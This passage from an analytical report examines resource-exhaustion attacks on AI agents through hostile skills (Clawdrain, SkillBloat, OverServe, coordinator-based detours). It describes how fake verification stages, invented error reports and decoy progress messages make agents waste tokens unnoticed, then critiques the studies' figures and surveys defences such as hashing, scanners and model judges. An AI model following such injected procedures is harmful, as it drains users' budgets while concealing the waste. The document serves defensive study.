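The skill presents the stages as a check that the data provider requires. Real providers do impose checks with several steps, so an agent can't tell from the structure alone that this one is fake. The user can't tell from the answer either, because the answer is correct.

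### From the first version to the second

The first version of the Clawdrain paper, from March 2026, tested one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reported that the attack multiplied token use by about 6 to 7, and by about 9 in a run that failed. Its table doesn't fully support the factor of 6, since it lists about 125,000 tokens under attack and 28,000 for the baseline, a factor of about 4.5.

The revised version covers three models and reports cumulative input, which counts every token each time the model reads it. The table shows the median for each setting, with the amplification factor in brackets.

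| Model | Ordinary request | 50 numbers, 2 stages | 1,000 numbers, 3 stages | 2,000 numbers, 5 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 (4.30) | 91,556 (6.86) | 218,697 (16.40) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 149,523 (2.77) | 147,991 (2.74) | 154,844 (2.87) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 256,792 (4.24) | 229,354 (3.79) | 310,394 (5.12), no correct result |

Here too, the amplification factor depends heavily on how many tokens an ordinary request uses. In the most demanding setting, Claude used about 90,000 more input tokens than Gemini, but its factor is less than a third as large because Gemini's ordinary request used only 13,337 input tokens, about a quarter of what the other two used. Gemini ran through Google's command-line program and the others through their providers' APIs, which may account for some of that gap.

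The baseline in each row is an ordinary request without the procedure, not the same job done with an honest version of the skill. As in the headline example, the factors would probably be lower with an honest skill as the baseline, but the experiments don't show by how much.

The table also cannot show which part of the procedure uses the most resources, because list length and number of stages rise together from one setting to the next. The wording changes too, since the mildest setting leaves the agent to discover the required length from the script's reply. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the combined effect, and they leave separating the effects of list writing, stages and repairs to later work.

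The spread between runs is unclear, and the paper doesn't state how many runs each median summarises. In a separate table, one successful Gemini run with lists of 2,000 numbers has a token amplification of 8.89, little more than half the median of 16.40, so the median is a poor forecast for any single request. The two numbers may have different denominators, because that table compares the run with a matched ordinary run instead of the median baseline. If that doesn't explain the gap, token amplification from the same attack on the same model varies by a factor of almost two.

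The direction and rough size of the effect are the best-supported findings. Every model used more input in every setting, well over twice as much even in the smallest case.

### Cached and uncached input

Most of the additional input was text the provider had already cached. The table below breaks down the figures for the most demanding setting. The original caption gives the units as thousands of tokens, but the figures match the other table only if they are single tokens. The last column is this report's own calculation, which assumes that cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price and that there is no surcharge for storing it.

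| Model | Condition | Uncached | Cached | Factor for all input | Factor after cache discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary | 1,251 | 12,086 | | |
| | Clawdrain | 20,474 | 198,223 | 16.40 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Ordinary | 5,076 | 48,935 | | |
| | Clawdrain | 7,719 | 147,125 | 2.87 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ordinary | 9,113 | 51,480 | | |
| | Clawdrain | 14,995 | 295,399 | 5.12 | 3.1 |

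For Claude, uncached input rose by a factor of only 1.6, while cached input rose by a factor of 5.7, so the discount on cached input removes much of the amplification. DeepSeek shows a weaker version of the same pattern. For Gemini, caching doesn't change the amplification factor, because cached text makes up 90.6% of the input in both conditions.

That constant share is odd, because the model rereads more old text in a longer session, so the cached share should rise, as it did for the other two models. Dong and colleagues used the provider's split only where it was available, and the Gemini figures may be partly estimated.

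The dollar amounts need a similar correction. The paper describes its costs as what a real user would be billed, but according to a note, they are upper bounds based on list prices without cache discounts. At list prices, the failed Claude run cost $1.01, compared with 19 cents for an ordinary request. With cached tokens at a tenth of the price, it would have cost about 21 cents, compared with 5 cents. DeepSeek's most expensive setting cost just over two cents even at list prices. A publisher would need many users or many repeated runs to do serious financial damage through a model that cheap.

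### Why writing a script helps only partly

In the most demanding setting, an agent that followed the instructions literally would write 10,000 numbers, which would take at least 20,000 tokens if each number and each comma takes at least one. Gemini's output was only 1,273 tokens, DeepSeek's 3,667 and Claude's 5,333. In the middle setting, Gemini used 567 output tokens, fewer than the 1,000 numbers in a single list.

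The agents had a shell, so they could generate the lists with a script. Gemini began by writing parts of a list itself and then switched to a script. DeepSeek wrote a script early on. Claude spent more of its output on trial and error. A command that generates 2,000 numbers is barely longer than one that generates 50, so with a script, list length has almost no effect on how much the agent outputs. Scripting also keeps long lists out of the history.

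Scripting reduces the text each call adds (*d* in the growth formula from the section on verbose outputs), but not the fixed system prompt and tool definitions (*P*), which the model rereads on every call. With a system prompt as long as OpenClaw's, a few extra calls add a lot of input even if their arguments are short. This fits DeepSeek's results, where the list grew fortyfold between the mildest and the most demanding setting and the input rose by less than 4%.

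In one DeepSeek run, the agent made six more model calls than in an ordinary request and used 3.14 times as many tokens. If its baseline was close to the median of 54,011 tokens, each extra call added about 19,000 tokens, mostly text the model had already read.

The same run suggests that a script can also avoid some of the rereading. The agent ran the skill's script only two more times than in the ordinary request, although the most demanding setting has five stages. The most likely explanation is that its program went through several stages within one command. The model rereads the context only when a command finishes and returns text, so stages completed inside a single command add almost no rereading. Gemini's run at the same list length made six extra calls to the skill's script, roughly one per stage, and nine extra calls to the model.

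DeepSeek managed this in a variant of the attack meant to make scripting harder. At each stage, the skill's script returns a new value that the next list must include, so the agent can't submit the same list twice. DeepSeek extracted the value from each reply and updated its program. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the variant only makes reuse take more work and doesn't defeat an agent that adapts.

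Neither agent submitted a faulty list, so repairs added nothing in either run. At least for competent models, the stages may cause more of the damage than the strict format.

Scripting is a real difference between the simulator and a working agent. In the simulator, the models wrote at least 57,000 tokens per request, while the highest output in the Clawdrain tests was a tenth of that. Part of the gap apparently arose because the simulator's tool server required more text, since about six calls per request would mean roughly 10,000 to 15,000 tokens each. Still, an agent that can run a program can meet almost any length requirement with little output of its own, and an attacker gains more by forcing additional calls to the model.

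### When the procedure fails

A successful run stops when the script releases its result, while a failing run continues until the agent gives up, reaches a limit or runs out of time. Each attempted repair in a failing run leaves the agent on the same stage and adds the rejected attempt, the error message and any new reasoning to the context. The run can easily use more tokens than a successful one without giving the user a result.

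The clearest example is Claude's run in the most demanding setting, which used more input tokens than any other run in the table and more than 15 times the output of an ordinary request, but didn't return the expected result. If the user then repeated the request without the skill, the two attempts would use about 371,000 input tokens in total, 6.1 times as many as an ordinary request. The March version reports the same pattern with Gemini, whose failed run had a factor of about 9, compared with 6 to 7 for successful runs.

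The Claude total is less certain than the other figures in the table because OpenClaw compacted the context during the run. Dong and colleagues combined the peak context size with the tokens processed after compaction. If they used the peak size instead of a running total, the figure of 5.12 is probably too low.

Experiments that count only successful attacks miss this kind of resource use. The January researchers tried to increase resource use while still letting the task succeed, which makes sense if the attacker wants to remain unnoticed. An attacker who only wants to use up a victim's quota doesn't need the task to succeed, and a procedure that the agent can't finish may work better.

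### What the user can see

A correct answer doesn't make the attack invisible, because users may see the steps that led to it. Dong and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- A chat interface can show each tool call with its arguments and output. A user who looks will see the same script run again and again. If the model writes the lists itself, thousands of numbers appear on the screen.
- A terminal interface that narrates the agent's work shows only short summaries. The skill takes advantage of this by having the agent display harmless progress messages.
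- A scheduled run may show nothing while it happens, although OpenClaw's logs and usage records still contain it.

When the model uses a script instead of writing everything out, the chat interface shows a short command, which looks much less suspicious than a page of numbers. This may make the remaining waste harder to notice.

Users can see the delay except in scheduled runs. The two runs described above took 24 seconds longer than an ordinary request with DeepSeek and 56 seconds longer with Gemini. A user who wants a headline might notice an extra minute, but nobody would notice it in a coding session that already takes half an hour.

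To put a number on visibility, Dong and colleagues propose this score:

stealth = *c* / (1 + Σ *w* × *e*)

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The sum covers calls to the model, calls to the skill's script, repairs and elapsed time. For each of these four signals, *e* is the increase over an ordinary run, normally as a proportion of that run's value, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 for how clearly the interface exposes the signal. If the interface exposes everything, the DeepSeek run scores 0.181 and the Gemini run, which wasted more and was easier to spot, scores 0.081.

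The score usefully separates the size of an attack from its visibility, but the weights are guesses, not based on observations of which signals users notice. If all the weights are zero, as in a scheduled run that nobody checks, every correct run scores 1 however much it costs. The formula also leaves out the bill, which may be the first sign of trouble for many users.

### Why amplification factors don't compare

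As in the headline example, a single run has several amplification factors, depending on what is measured. With Claude in the middle setting, Clawdrain multiplied input tokens by 3.79, output tokens by 10.59 and the list-price cost by 3.97. Reporting only the output factor can therefore make the attack look more severe than reporting only the input factor.

Reporting the highest of several runs can also raise an amplification factor. In *SkillBloat*, Zheng and Chen (2026) had a model rewrite 50 real skills so that coding agents would use more tokens. For each skill, they tried 15 kinds of extra work, one of which resembles Clawdrain's repeated verification, and then refined the best candidate five times. They reported the one of these roughly 20 runs that used the most tokens. On average, it used 5.42 to 10.15 times as many tokens as the original skill, depending on the agent and model, and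 the highest single factor was 75.86. This is a fair measure of what a determined attacker can find, but the highest of 20 runs is partly a matter of chance, so the same skill would be expected to use fewer tokens if run again.

In one of the paper's examples of an invented procedure, the user asks Codex, running GPT-5.5, to sort the entries in a meditation log into four categories. With the original skill, the agent runs three commands, uses 38,410 tokens and costs $0.21. With the rewritten skill, a script reports made-up errors, so the agent keeps checking and revising its files. It runs 28 commands, uses just over a million tokens and costs $5.41.

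That is a factor of 26, but the job was cheap to begin with. Over all 50 tasks, the bill for GPT-5.5 rose from $133.34 to $464.31, a factor of 3.5, while the token factors for individual tasks averaged 6.0. That average gives every task equal weight, but cheap tasks tend to produce the largest factors and add little to the total the user pays.

An agent's turn limit can also determine how much an attack multiplies its tool calls. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by a customer on an online service that pays for its own agent. The customer supplies a tool that reports whether a background process has finished, and asks the agent to confirm completion before stopping. The agent keeps checking while the process remains unfinished. On one task, creating a channel and posting a message, Qwen3.8-27B made 40 tool calls with a limit of 40 turns, 10 times the normal number.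 In another test of that task, with a limit of 200, it made 200 calls, 40 times the normal number. Both multiples are essentially the limit divided by the four or five calls the task normally takes.

The four sets of results differ in almost every respect that matters:

| Attack | What it counts | Baseline | What the number represents | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server, January 2026 | Output tokens | Same requests, honest server | One result per model and benchmark | 65–658 |
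| Clawdrain, revised (Dong and colleagues) | Cumulative input tokens | Ordinary request without the procedure | Median of an unstated number of runs | 2.74–16.40 |
| SkillBloat (Zheng and Chen) | Input and output tokens | Same task with the original skill, average of three runs | Most expensive of about 20 runs, averaged over 50 tasks | 5.42–10.15 |
| OverServe (Yu and colleagues) | Tool calls, API requests or seconds | Same task without the attack | Selected tasks, many stopped by a limit | 1.38–93.88 |

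The papers also differ in whether their reported results include failures. Clawdrain's table includes a failed run. In SkillBloat, 12% of the selected attacks on GPT-5.5 did not complete the task. Every reported OverServe run passed the checks for the original task.

Readers can rarely convert one amplification factor into another, because the cost of an extra tool call depends on context length, caching and how much the model writes. Absolute figures are easier to apply elsewhere. If a study reports the tokens used with and without the attack, a reader can apply current prices and judge whether the difference matters, even if the baseline is unusually small.

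A direct comparison requires the same models, tasks and limits. Yu and colleagues compared their attack, OverServe, with three others on two models and two tasks, with a limit of 40 turns. While the background process remained unfinished, OverServe multiplied tool calls by 7 to 10. LoopTrap, which interferes with an agent's judgement of whether it has finished, multiplied them by 2.5 to 10, and the other two attacks stayed below 2. On one task with Qwen, OverServe and LoopTrap both reached 10 because they used all 40 turns, so that result doesn't show which was stronger. The comparison did not include Clawdrain, SkillBloat or the January attack on tool servers.

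## Unnecessary work that still completes the task

A well-designed skill may also add steps, such as having the agent recalculate an invoice's total before saving the file. Most users would gladly pay for that check. An attacker can add similar-looking steps that serve no purpose. The invoice is correct either way, so the user can't tell from it whether the extra work was worth paying for.

### Correct answers and necessary routes

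Most tests of agents check the result, not the steps that led to it. A step is necessary if leaving it out would make the result wrong or take away a good reason to trust it. If an attacker adds only unnecessary steps, the agent will still pass any test of the result. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a proposed defence against resource exhaustion, counts an attack as successful even if the agent finishes the job, because the harm is the excess resource use.

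Agents waste effort even without an attacker, which makes it hard to tell which steps are necessary. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents often reopened and re-edited the same files.

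The user's wording also affects token use. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), another study of coding agents, reducing a full specification to a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7%. An experiment on hostile skills has to separate the effect of the attack from all this ordinary variation.

### A definition of the detour

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Detour Hijacking*, define one kind of unnecessary work by comparing two runs of the same task. The clean run has only the user's normal skills, and the attacked run has one hostile skill as well. Convergent Detour Hijacking (CDH) has occurred if all four of these conditions hold:

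1. In the attacked run, the agent selects and loads the hostile skill.
2. The attacked run uses every skill that the clean run used.
3. The attacked run also uses at least one legitimate skill that the clean run did not.
4. Both runs complete the task.

In one of the paper's examples, the user makes a request about a password vault. The hostile skill makes the agent first use two legitimate skills to check the computer's readiness and connections. Each check seems reasonable by itself, but the agent completed the task without them in the clean run.

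Because the definition doesn't include resource use or intent, a run can meet it without using more tokens, though that would be unusual, and so can a run with a skill written in good faith. The definition also misses some waste. If a malicious skill makes the agent call the same document checker twenty times, and the clean run called it once, the third condition isn't met.

### How the attack works

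The attacker publishes one text-only skill, can't change it afterwards, and never sees the user's requests or the agent's progress. Clawdrain requires more control because its script responds to the agent at each stage.

Liu and colleagues call the hostile skill a coordinator because its description presents it as an organiser of other skills. The skill leaves the work to them, so the agent has no reason to drop the ones it needs. Once loaded, the skill's body describes a procedure in which several legitimate skills supposedly depend on one another. The procedure limits the number of extra calls and then returns the agent to the original request. This limit helps the attacker because endless calls could make the task fail and alert the user.

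The researchers sorted the 53 skills in OpenClaw's default registry into nine groups by function, such as communication or developer tools, and built one coordinator for each group. GPT-5.5 wrote tasks that required at least two skills from the same group. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 536 tasks. They used 45 to develop the descriptions and the other 491 to test the coordinators.

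Each task ran on an isolated machine, with and without the matching coordinator. Simulated versions replaced skills that needed outside accounts. Four people then judged whether the agent had completed the task, without knowing whether the coordinator had been present. All four agreed in 96.3% of cases.

### Results on six models

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent loaded the coordinator in 80.02% of tasks. In the tasks where it did so and the runs with and without the coordinator both succeeded, token use rose by 66.91% and running time by 92.45%. The agent completed 93.6% of all tasks without the coordinator and 94.3% with it.

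The table gives results for all six models. The last column comes from a second test in which the agent handled two related tasks in one session.

| Model | Coordinator loaded | Change in tokens | Change in time | Extra skill calls per task | Change in tokens, two-task sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.00% | +73.77% | +45.30% | 1.66 | +39.23% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.02% | +66.91% | +92.45% | 2.20 | +91.20% |
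| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.35% | +49.60% | −10.53% | 1.65 | +107.12% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 81.43% | +68.38% | +10.22% | 1.43 | +36.54% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84.32% | +78.84% | +3.43% | 2.02 | +103.25% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 96.60% | +80.81% | +26.99% | 1.43 | +83.08% |

Across the six models, 70.82% to 80.51% of the tasks that the clean run completed met all four conditions. Completion rates with and without the coordinator differed by at most 1.5 percentage points, so a user who looked only at the results would not have noticed a difference.

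In a separate test, the researchers showed four of the models only the names and descriptions of the skills and asked which ones each task needed. The models included the coordinator in 4.80% to 14.20% of their answers, but working agents loaded it far more often. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a working agent may answer without loading any skill. One possible reason for the difference is that the researchers adjusted the final descriptions to working agents. An agent may also open a skill to see what it contains, even if it would not list that skill as necessary.

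### How much of the increase comes from the attack

The researchers also tested the coordinator's description and body separately, on 89 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One version combined the attractive description with a harmless body, and the other combined a bland description with the hostile body. The averages below include tasks in which the agent never loaded the coordinator.

| Version | Tasks in which the agent loaded it | Change in tokens | Change in time | Extra skill calls |
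|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 70 of 89 | +57.9% | +76.7% | 2.01 |
| Attractive description, harmless body | 70 of 89 | +29.1% | +57.4% | 0.22 |
| Bland description, hostile body | 3 of 89 | +29.1% | +62.4% | 1.08 |

The last row is a problem for the headline figures. The agent read the hostile body in only three tasks, where token use rose by an average of 44.4%. Those three tasks can account for only 1.5 percentage points of the overall 29.1% increase. In the other 86 tasks, the only difference from a clean run was one more bland entry in the list of skills, yet token use still rose by an average of almost 29%.

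Part of this may come from averaging percentages. Suppose two runs of a task use 10,000 and 20,000 tokens purely by chance. The change is +100% if the clean run used 10,000 and −50% if it used 20,000, so the average is +25% even though there is no real difference. Variation as large as Bai and colleagues observed could therefore explain most of the 29%. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that repeated runs differed by a factor of only 1.34, which would explain about four percentage points. The clean runs may also have used unusually few tokens, since all three versions used more.

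The full attack still used clearly more tokens than either half, so the detour probably has a real effect. If the unexplained 29% also applies to the full attack, the coordinator itself multiplies token use by about 1.2 rather than 1.6. The time figures are even weaker evidence, because running time rose by 62.4% with a hostile body that the agent almost never read, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran faster under attack while using about 50% more tokens. Differences in server speed may account for much of the 92.45% increase.

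The paper also gives exactly the same increases for the full attack in two tables, one covering all 89 tasks and the other only those in which the agent loaded the coordinator. The figures could match only if the 19 remaining tasks had the same averages, so one set is probably mislabelled. Running each task twice without the coordinator would show how much two clean runs differ in tokens and in the skills they use.

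### Requests from real users

A language model wrote the 491 tasks after reading the skill descriptions, and each task was paired with a coordinator for the same group of skills. Three experienced OpenClaw users who had not worked on the attack then wrote 30 more requests, some of which combined skills from different groups. The agent loaded the coordinator in only ten of these 30 requests (33.33%). All ten met the definition of CDH, averaging 45.3% more tokens and 2.6 extra skill calls.

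The lower selection rate matters more to the user's bill than the difference in tokens per attack. Suppose a user spends $100 a month on tasks of equal size, the bill rises in proportion to tokens, and the coordinator costs nothing when the agent doesn't load it. The coordinator would add about $54 a month at the benchmark's rates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but about $15 at the rates for the independently written requests. Thirty requests are too few for a precise estimate, but they are closer to what an ordinary user would type.

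### Rewriting a skill the user already wants

CDH works only if the agent loads an additional skill. SkillBloat, the attack by Zheng and Chen, avoids that step by rewriting the skill the task calls for. The attacker must control that skill or get the user to install an altered copy, but can then tailor the extra work to one job. This helps explain why SkillBloat's amplification factors are several times higher than CDH's.

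The test used two coding agents, with two models each, on 50 pairs of a real skill and a task. The tasks ranged from software engineering to biomedical analysis. The table shows the most expensive attack found for each task.

| Agent and model | Average factor, total tokens | Median factor | Tasks completed with original skill | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7-Flash | 9.31 | 4.89 | 76% | 80% |
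| Claude Code, GLM-5 | 5.42 | 4.02 | 90% | 92% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.15 | 6.10 | 86% | 92% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 6.01 | 4.36 | 94% | 88% |

The medians are well below the averages because a few tasks had very large factors. The stronger model in each pair was less affected, which might mean that better models skip more of the pointless steps. Of the 15 kinds of extra work that Zheng and Chen tried, false error reports most often ranked first. They led the agent to repeat and recheck finished work.

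The higher completion rates in three rows don't show that the attacks improved the work. Each of the 50 tasks counts for two percentage points, so the differences amount to one to three tasks. The judge was GLM-5, one of the four language models under test, and it read the agent's final answer and evidence from the output files. The attacks led agents to produce more reports and records, which may have made the work look more thorough to that judge. The human judgments in the CDH study are better evidence that an attack can leave results intact.

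### Testing the SkillBloat figures

Zheng and Chen reported only the run that used the most resources out of about 20 attacked runs, so their method would produce a factor above 1 even if the rewritten skills had no effect. If runs vary as much as Bai and colleagues found, and the variation is roughly log-normal, the largest of 20 runs with an unchanged skill would use about 1.8 times the average. Chance could therefore inflate the reported factors noticeably, but it can't account for an average of 5.42, let alone 10.15.

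After trying the 15 kinds of extra work once each, Zheng and Chen had an average factor of 5.78 across the four setups. In the second stage of the attack, five more rewrites that used feedback from earlier runs raised it to 7.72. Five more rewrites without feedback raised it from 5.78 to 7.19, so almost three-quarters of the improvement came from trying more versions and keeping the best.

The best check against luck is a test on new inputs. The researchers ran ten of the rewritten skills, unchanged, on three new inputs each, all of the same kind as the original, such as a different source document. On average, the skills kept 92% of their original amplification factor, and seven of the ten kept at least 82%. If the original figures had been mostly luck, they should have fallen much further. The test covered only Claude Code with GLM-5, which had the lowest average of the setups, and the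 75.86-fold maximum came from a different setup. The typical factor of around 5 for GLM-5 is therefore fairly well supported, but the maximum could be largely due to chance.

The attacks on GPT-5.5 added an average of $6.62 to each task's cost. The meditation-log task had one of the highest amplification factors, but its added cost of $5.20 was below that average.

Even those dollar amounts are probably too high for a user with caching. The token count and price for the attacked meditation task imply that it was billed for about a million input tokens at the full rate and only about 14,000 output tokens. If nine-tenths of the input tokens were cached and billed at a tenth of that rate, the task would cost about $1.36 instead of $5.41.

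### What a publisher could gain

One objection is that wasting someone else's tokens earns the attacker nothing. Criminals who can get a hostile skill installed have more profitable options than adding six dollars to a stranger's bill. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes ClawHub skills that installed malware or sent the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets to the attacker. Another skill, bob-p2p, had agents buy worthless $BOB tokens and sent the payment to infrastructure the attacker controlled, according to SC Media's *Novel AI agent-powered crypto scam uncovered*.

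The objection applies more to attackers who want money than to those who want to cause damage. *Bounded Autonomy* lists three goals for an attacker: to impose costs on users or service operators, to exhaust their budgets and to interrupt their work. Exhausting a budget can hurt even users whose bills don't rise. If a subscription has a token limit that normally covers 100 tasks, a 66.91% increase in tokens per task would exhaust it after about 60. A team could then lose access to its agent in the middle of a working day.

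A company might also use CDH to make a rival's product look slow or expensive. CDH suits this because the extra calls go to other publishers' skills, so a user who checks which skills used the most tokens may blame the legitimate ones. Targeting a particular rival through a public registry is harder because the publisher can't choose who installs the skill. The attacker would need a skill used mainly by the rival's customers, or access to a repository that the rival's staff share.

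The attack can be cheap relative to the damage. In the GPT-5.5 experiments, testing a rewritten skill took about 20 attacked runs, at no more than roughly $9.29 each, plus three ordinary runs. The average cost was therefore below about $200, excluding the model that wrote the text. At an extra $6.62 per use, the victims' losses would exceed $200 after about 30 uses. CDH may be cheaper still because one coordinator serves many tasks.

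A publisher could also profit by having the agent do useful work for someone else. *The Swarm*, a skill publicly listed on ClawHub, has its users' agents "trade work for work". The agents earn points by watching YouTube channels and completing other tasks, then spend them on similar help for their users' channels. The listing describes this openly, so someone who installs the skill has agreed to it. One copy of the page warns of suspicious patterns, while another shows that the skill passed its audits. If a publisher hid the same arrangement inside an invoice skill, they would get free labour at the user's expense, and the invoices would still be correct.

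No known resource attack by a skill has been tied to any of these motives. They are still reasons someone might attack without direct profit, but profit is the usual motive behind the malicious skills found so far, which probably explains why theft is so much more common than resource attacks.

### Evidence outside the laboratory

No one appears to have published a confirmed case of a skill in a public registry that was designed to waste resources. CDH and SkillBloat are research attacks run in controlled environments, and Zheng and Chen did not release their rewritten skills.

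The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no such skill exists, because the two surveys of skills.rest and skillsmp.com had no category for excessive consumption. Snyk's February 2026 audit of 3,984 skills did report prompt injection, but needless checks count as prompt injection only if someone recognises that they go against the user's interest. Users may not notice either, because when an agent's costs already vary by a factor of two, they have little reason to investigate a job that costs 67% more.

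Incident reports offer only indirect evidence. The security organisation OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models. OWASP (2026) states that its latest edition, which moved "unbounded consumption", the lack of proper limits on resource use, from tenth place to sixth, draws on thousands of real incidents. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security firm's analysis of the list, incident data carry only 25% of the weight and a community vote counts for more. The category also includes attacks through stolen access keys and attempts to copy a model by sending it huge numbers of queries. Its rise reflects growing concern about costs but provides little evidence about skills.

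The security company Forcepoint simulated one scenario from the list, in which a poisoned source keeps giving a research agent more topics to investigate. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. The researchers set both the maximum of 500 calls and the price of two cents per call, so the $10 doesn't measure what a real attack would cost. Forcepoint told SC Media that it had not yet seen a real example of this scenario (*Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*).

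Accidental waste, by contrast, does happen outside laboratories, as the runaway OpenClaw heartbeats showed. A hostile skill would produce the same kind of bill, so it is hard to tell from costs alone whether anyone has already tried one.

### A sincere but wasteful skill

Suppose an invoice skill's author once sent a customer the wrong total and now has the agent check every invoice five times, using the user's installed spreadsheet and PDF skills. The invoice skill's description mentions careful checking but not the number of checks. The author gains nothing from the extra tokens and believes that every check makes errors less likely.

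This skill meets the four conditions for CDH on almost any invoice. The agent loads it, keeps the skills it would have used anyway, adds two more and finishes the job. In SC Media, Forcepoint's researcher describes an attacker adding a harmless-looking request to examine an answer from every angle, which makes the model use far more tokens than the question needs. That example is similarly ambiguous, because a conscientious author might write almost the same request.

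Whether the checks are wasteful depends on the errors they catch. Suppose one invoice in 200 is wrong, a wrong invoice costs $50 to correct, and each check costs 10 cents and catches 90% of the remaining errors. The first check saves an average of 22.5 cents per invoice, more than twice its cost. It leaves one wrong invoice in 2,000, so the second check saves only 2.25 cents, less than it costs. Together, the five checks cost 50 cents and save just under 25 cents per invoice. In practice, the later checks may save less than this, because the same model can miss the same mistake every time.

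Comparing only successful runs can't show the value of the first check. If the clean run gets an invoice total wrong and the checked run corrects it, the fourth condition excludes the pair because the clean run failed, even though such invoices are what justify the check. A fair test would process many invoices with and without each check, include the failures, and compare the cost of the errors prevented with the cost of the tokens.

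Bai and colleagues' results suggest that extra effort often brings little accuracy, but in their high-effort runs the agent happened to wander rather than follow a planned check. A skill's author could therefore reasonably reply that planned extra checks are worthwhile for invoices. That reply doesn't work for a script that reports invented errors, as in SkillBloat's most successful method, because its checks cannot find real ones.

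The invoice skill is therefore a bad product, not an attack, if its author sincerely expects the checks to help. The user should keep the first check and remove the other four, whatever the author intended. Intent matters more to the registry, which has to decide whether to ask the author for a correction or ban the account.

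## Checking skills before they are installed

Registries and users prefer to vet a skill before an agent reads it. They can check who published it, what its files contain and how it behaves in a trial run. Each check supports a different conclusion, and a correct result may be out of date a week later.

### Publisher and version

A publisher can digitally sign a skill's files with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can then check that exactly those files were signed with that key. Unless someone has stolen the key, a valid signature establishes where the skill came from, but it is not evidence that the publisher is honest or careful.

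Knowing the publisher still helps, because many malicious skills tend to come from the same few accounts. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* collected from ClawHub, and Zhao and colleagues traced 88% of the 627 malicious skills they confirmed there to two publishers. A registry that has caught one such skill can check everything else from the same account. This helps less if the attacker can open another account.

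Pinning a version means accepting only one release of a skill. It works reliably only with a content hash, since a publisher may be able to put the same version number on different files. A content hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the code. If a team reviews a skill, records its hash and has the installer reject anything else, everyone on the team gets the text that the reviewer saw. However, legitimate fixes then also have to wait for a review.

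A hash covers only the files that went into it. AIR's demonstration skill would have passed a hash check throughout, because the hostile text was on a linked page. Snyk describes a skill from moltbook.com that runs every few hours, checks for a new version and overwrites its own instructions if it finds one. The site's operator can therefore change what every user's agent does without any review. A hash check at installation would accept this skill, and only a check each time the agent loads it would detect the replaced files.

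### Searching for known patterns

The simplest scanners search a skill's files for patterns that have been dangerous before, such as known malware or a command that downloads and runs code. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) argues that fixed rules suit known components with a recognisable signature, because rules are fast and give the same answer every time. Detecting flaws that depend on what a text means requires a language model. When a rule finds a match, someone still has to decide whether the skill has a good reason to contain that pattern.

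Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, tested how much a scanner can do without a language model. Their program gives each skill a score based on five checks:

- how many risky commands it contains
- whether parts of it have the statistical profile of encoded data
- whether sensitive data flows to a network connection
- whether its code combines libraries in unusual ways
- whether the code does things that the skill's declared abilities don't include

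The program caught 62.4% of 266 malicious skills and wrongly flagged about 5% of 2,000 real skills. All 266 were synthetic, and the researchers made most of them by inserting an attack into a real skill. Detection ranged from 93% for data theft to zero for one small category whose commands also appear in ordinary maintenance scripts.

The program's main attraction is its speed of 142 skills a second. The researchers also ran it on the SKILL.md files of 138,133 real skills, and it flagged 1.75% of them. They read the highest-scoring ones and found that most were legitimate security tools.

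### Reading text and code together

Some attacks are visible only when several files are read together. *MalSkills* describes a troubleshooting skill whose SKILL.md asks the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files. A settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. Each part would be normal in some other skill.

SCS, the scanner that Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, handles this by treating instructions like code. A language model translates each step in SKILL.md into simple operations, such as reading a file or sending data. SCS links these to the operations in the skill's scripts and tracks every piece of data through both, recording how far to trust its source, how sensitive it is and which operations produced it. It then applies fixed rules to flag problems, such as sensitive data reaching an operation that sends it over the network.

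The model therefore translates the instructions but makes few of the security judgements. In a test on 400 instruction steps from real skills, 92.5% to 94.5% of the translations were fully correct, depending on the model. SCS also traced the presentation file from the "backup" step to the upload in the real-world skill described earlier. Two purely rule-based scanners had passed that skill as harmless.

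*MalSkills* builds a similar map of risky operations and the data that connects them, but relies more on a language model for the verdict. Without the model's final judgement, its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 49%. Fixed rules could find risky operations but were bad at recognising which of them were legitimate.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also read a whole skill and check whether its actions fit its stated purpose. This can catch hostile instructions that involve no code, but the results depend on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, *MalSkills* caught 70% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 14% of harmless ones. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it caught 95% and wrongly flagged 24%.

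The judge also reads text that an attacker may have written, so it is itself vulnerable to prompt injection. For this reason, Yang and colleagues designed their scanner, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, to treat the files it examines as untrusted.

Checking skills also uses tokens. SCS used an average of 13.7 million tokens to examine 234 skills, or about 58,500 per skill, and AI-Infra-Guard used about 243,000 per skill in the same test. Both per-skill figures are many times the length of a typical skill.

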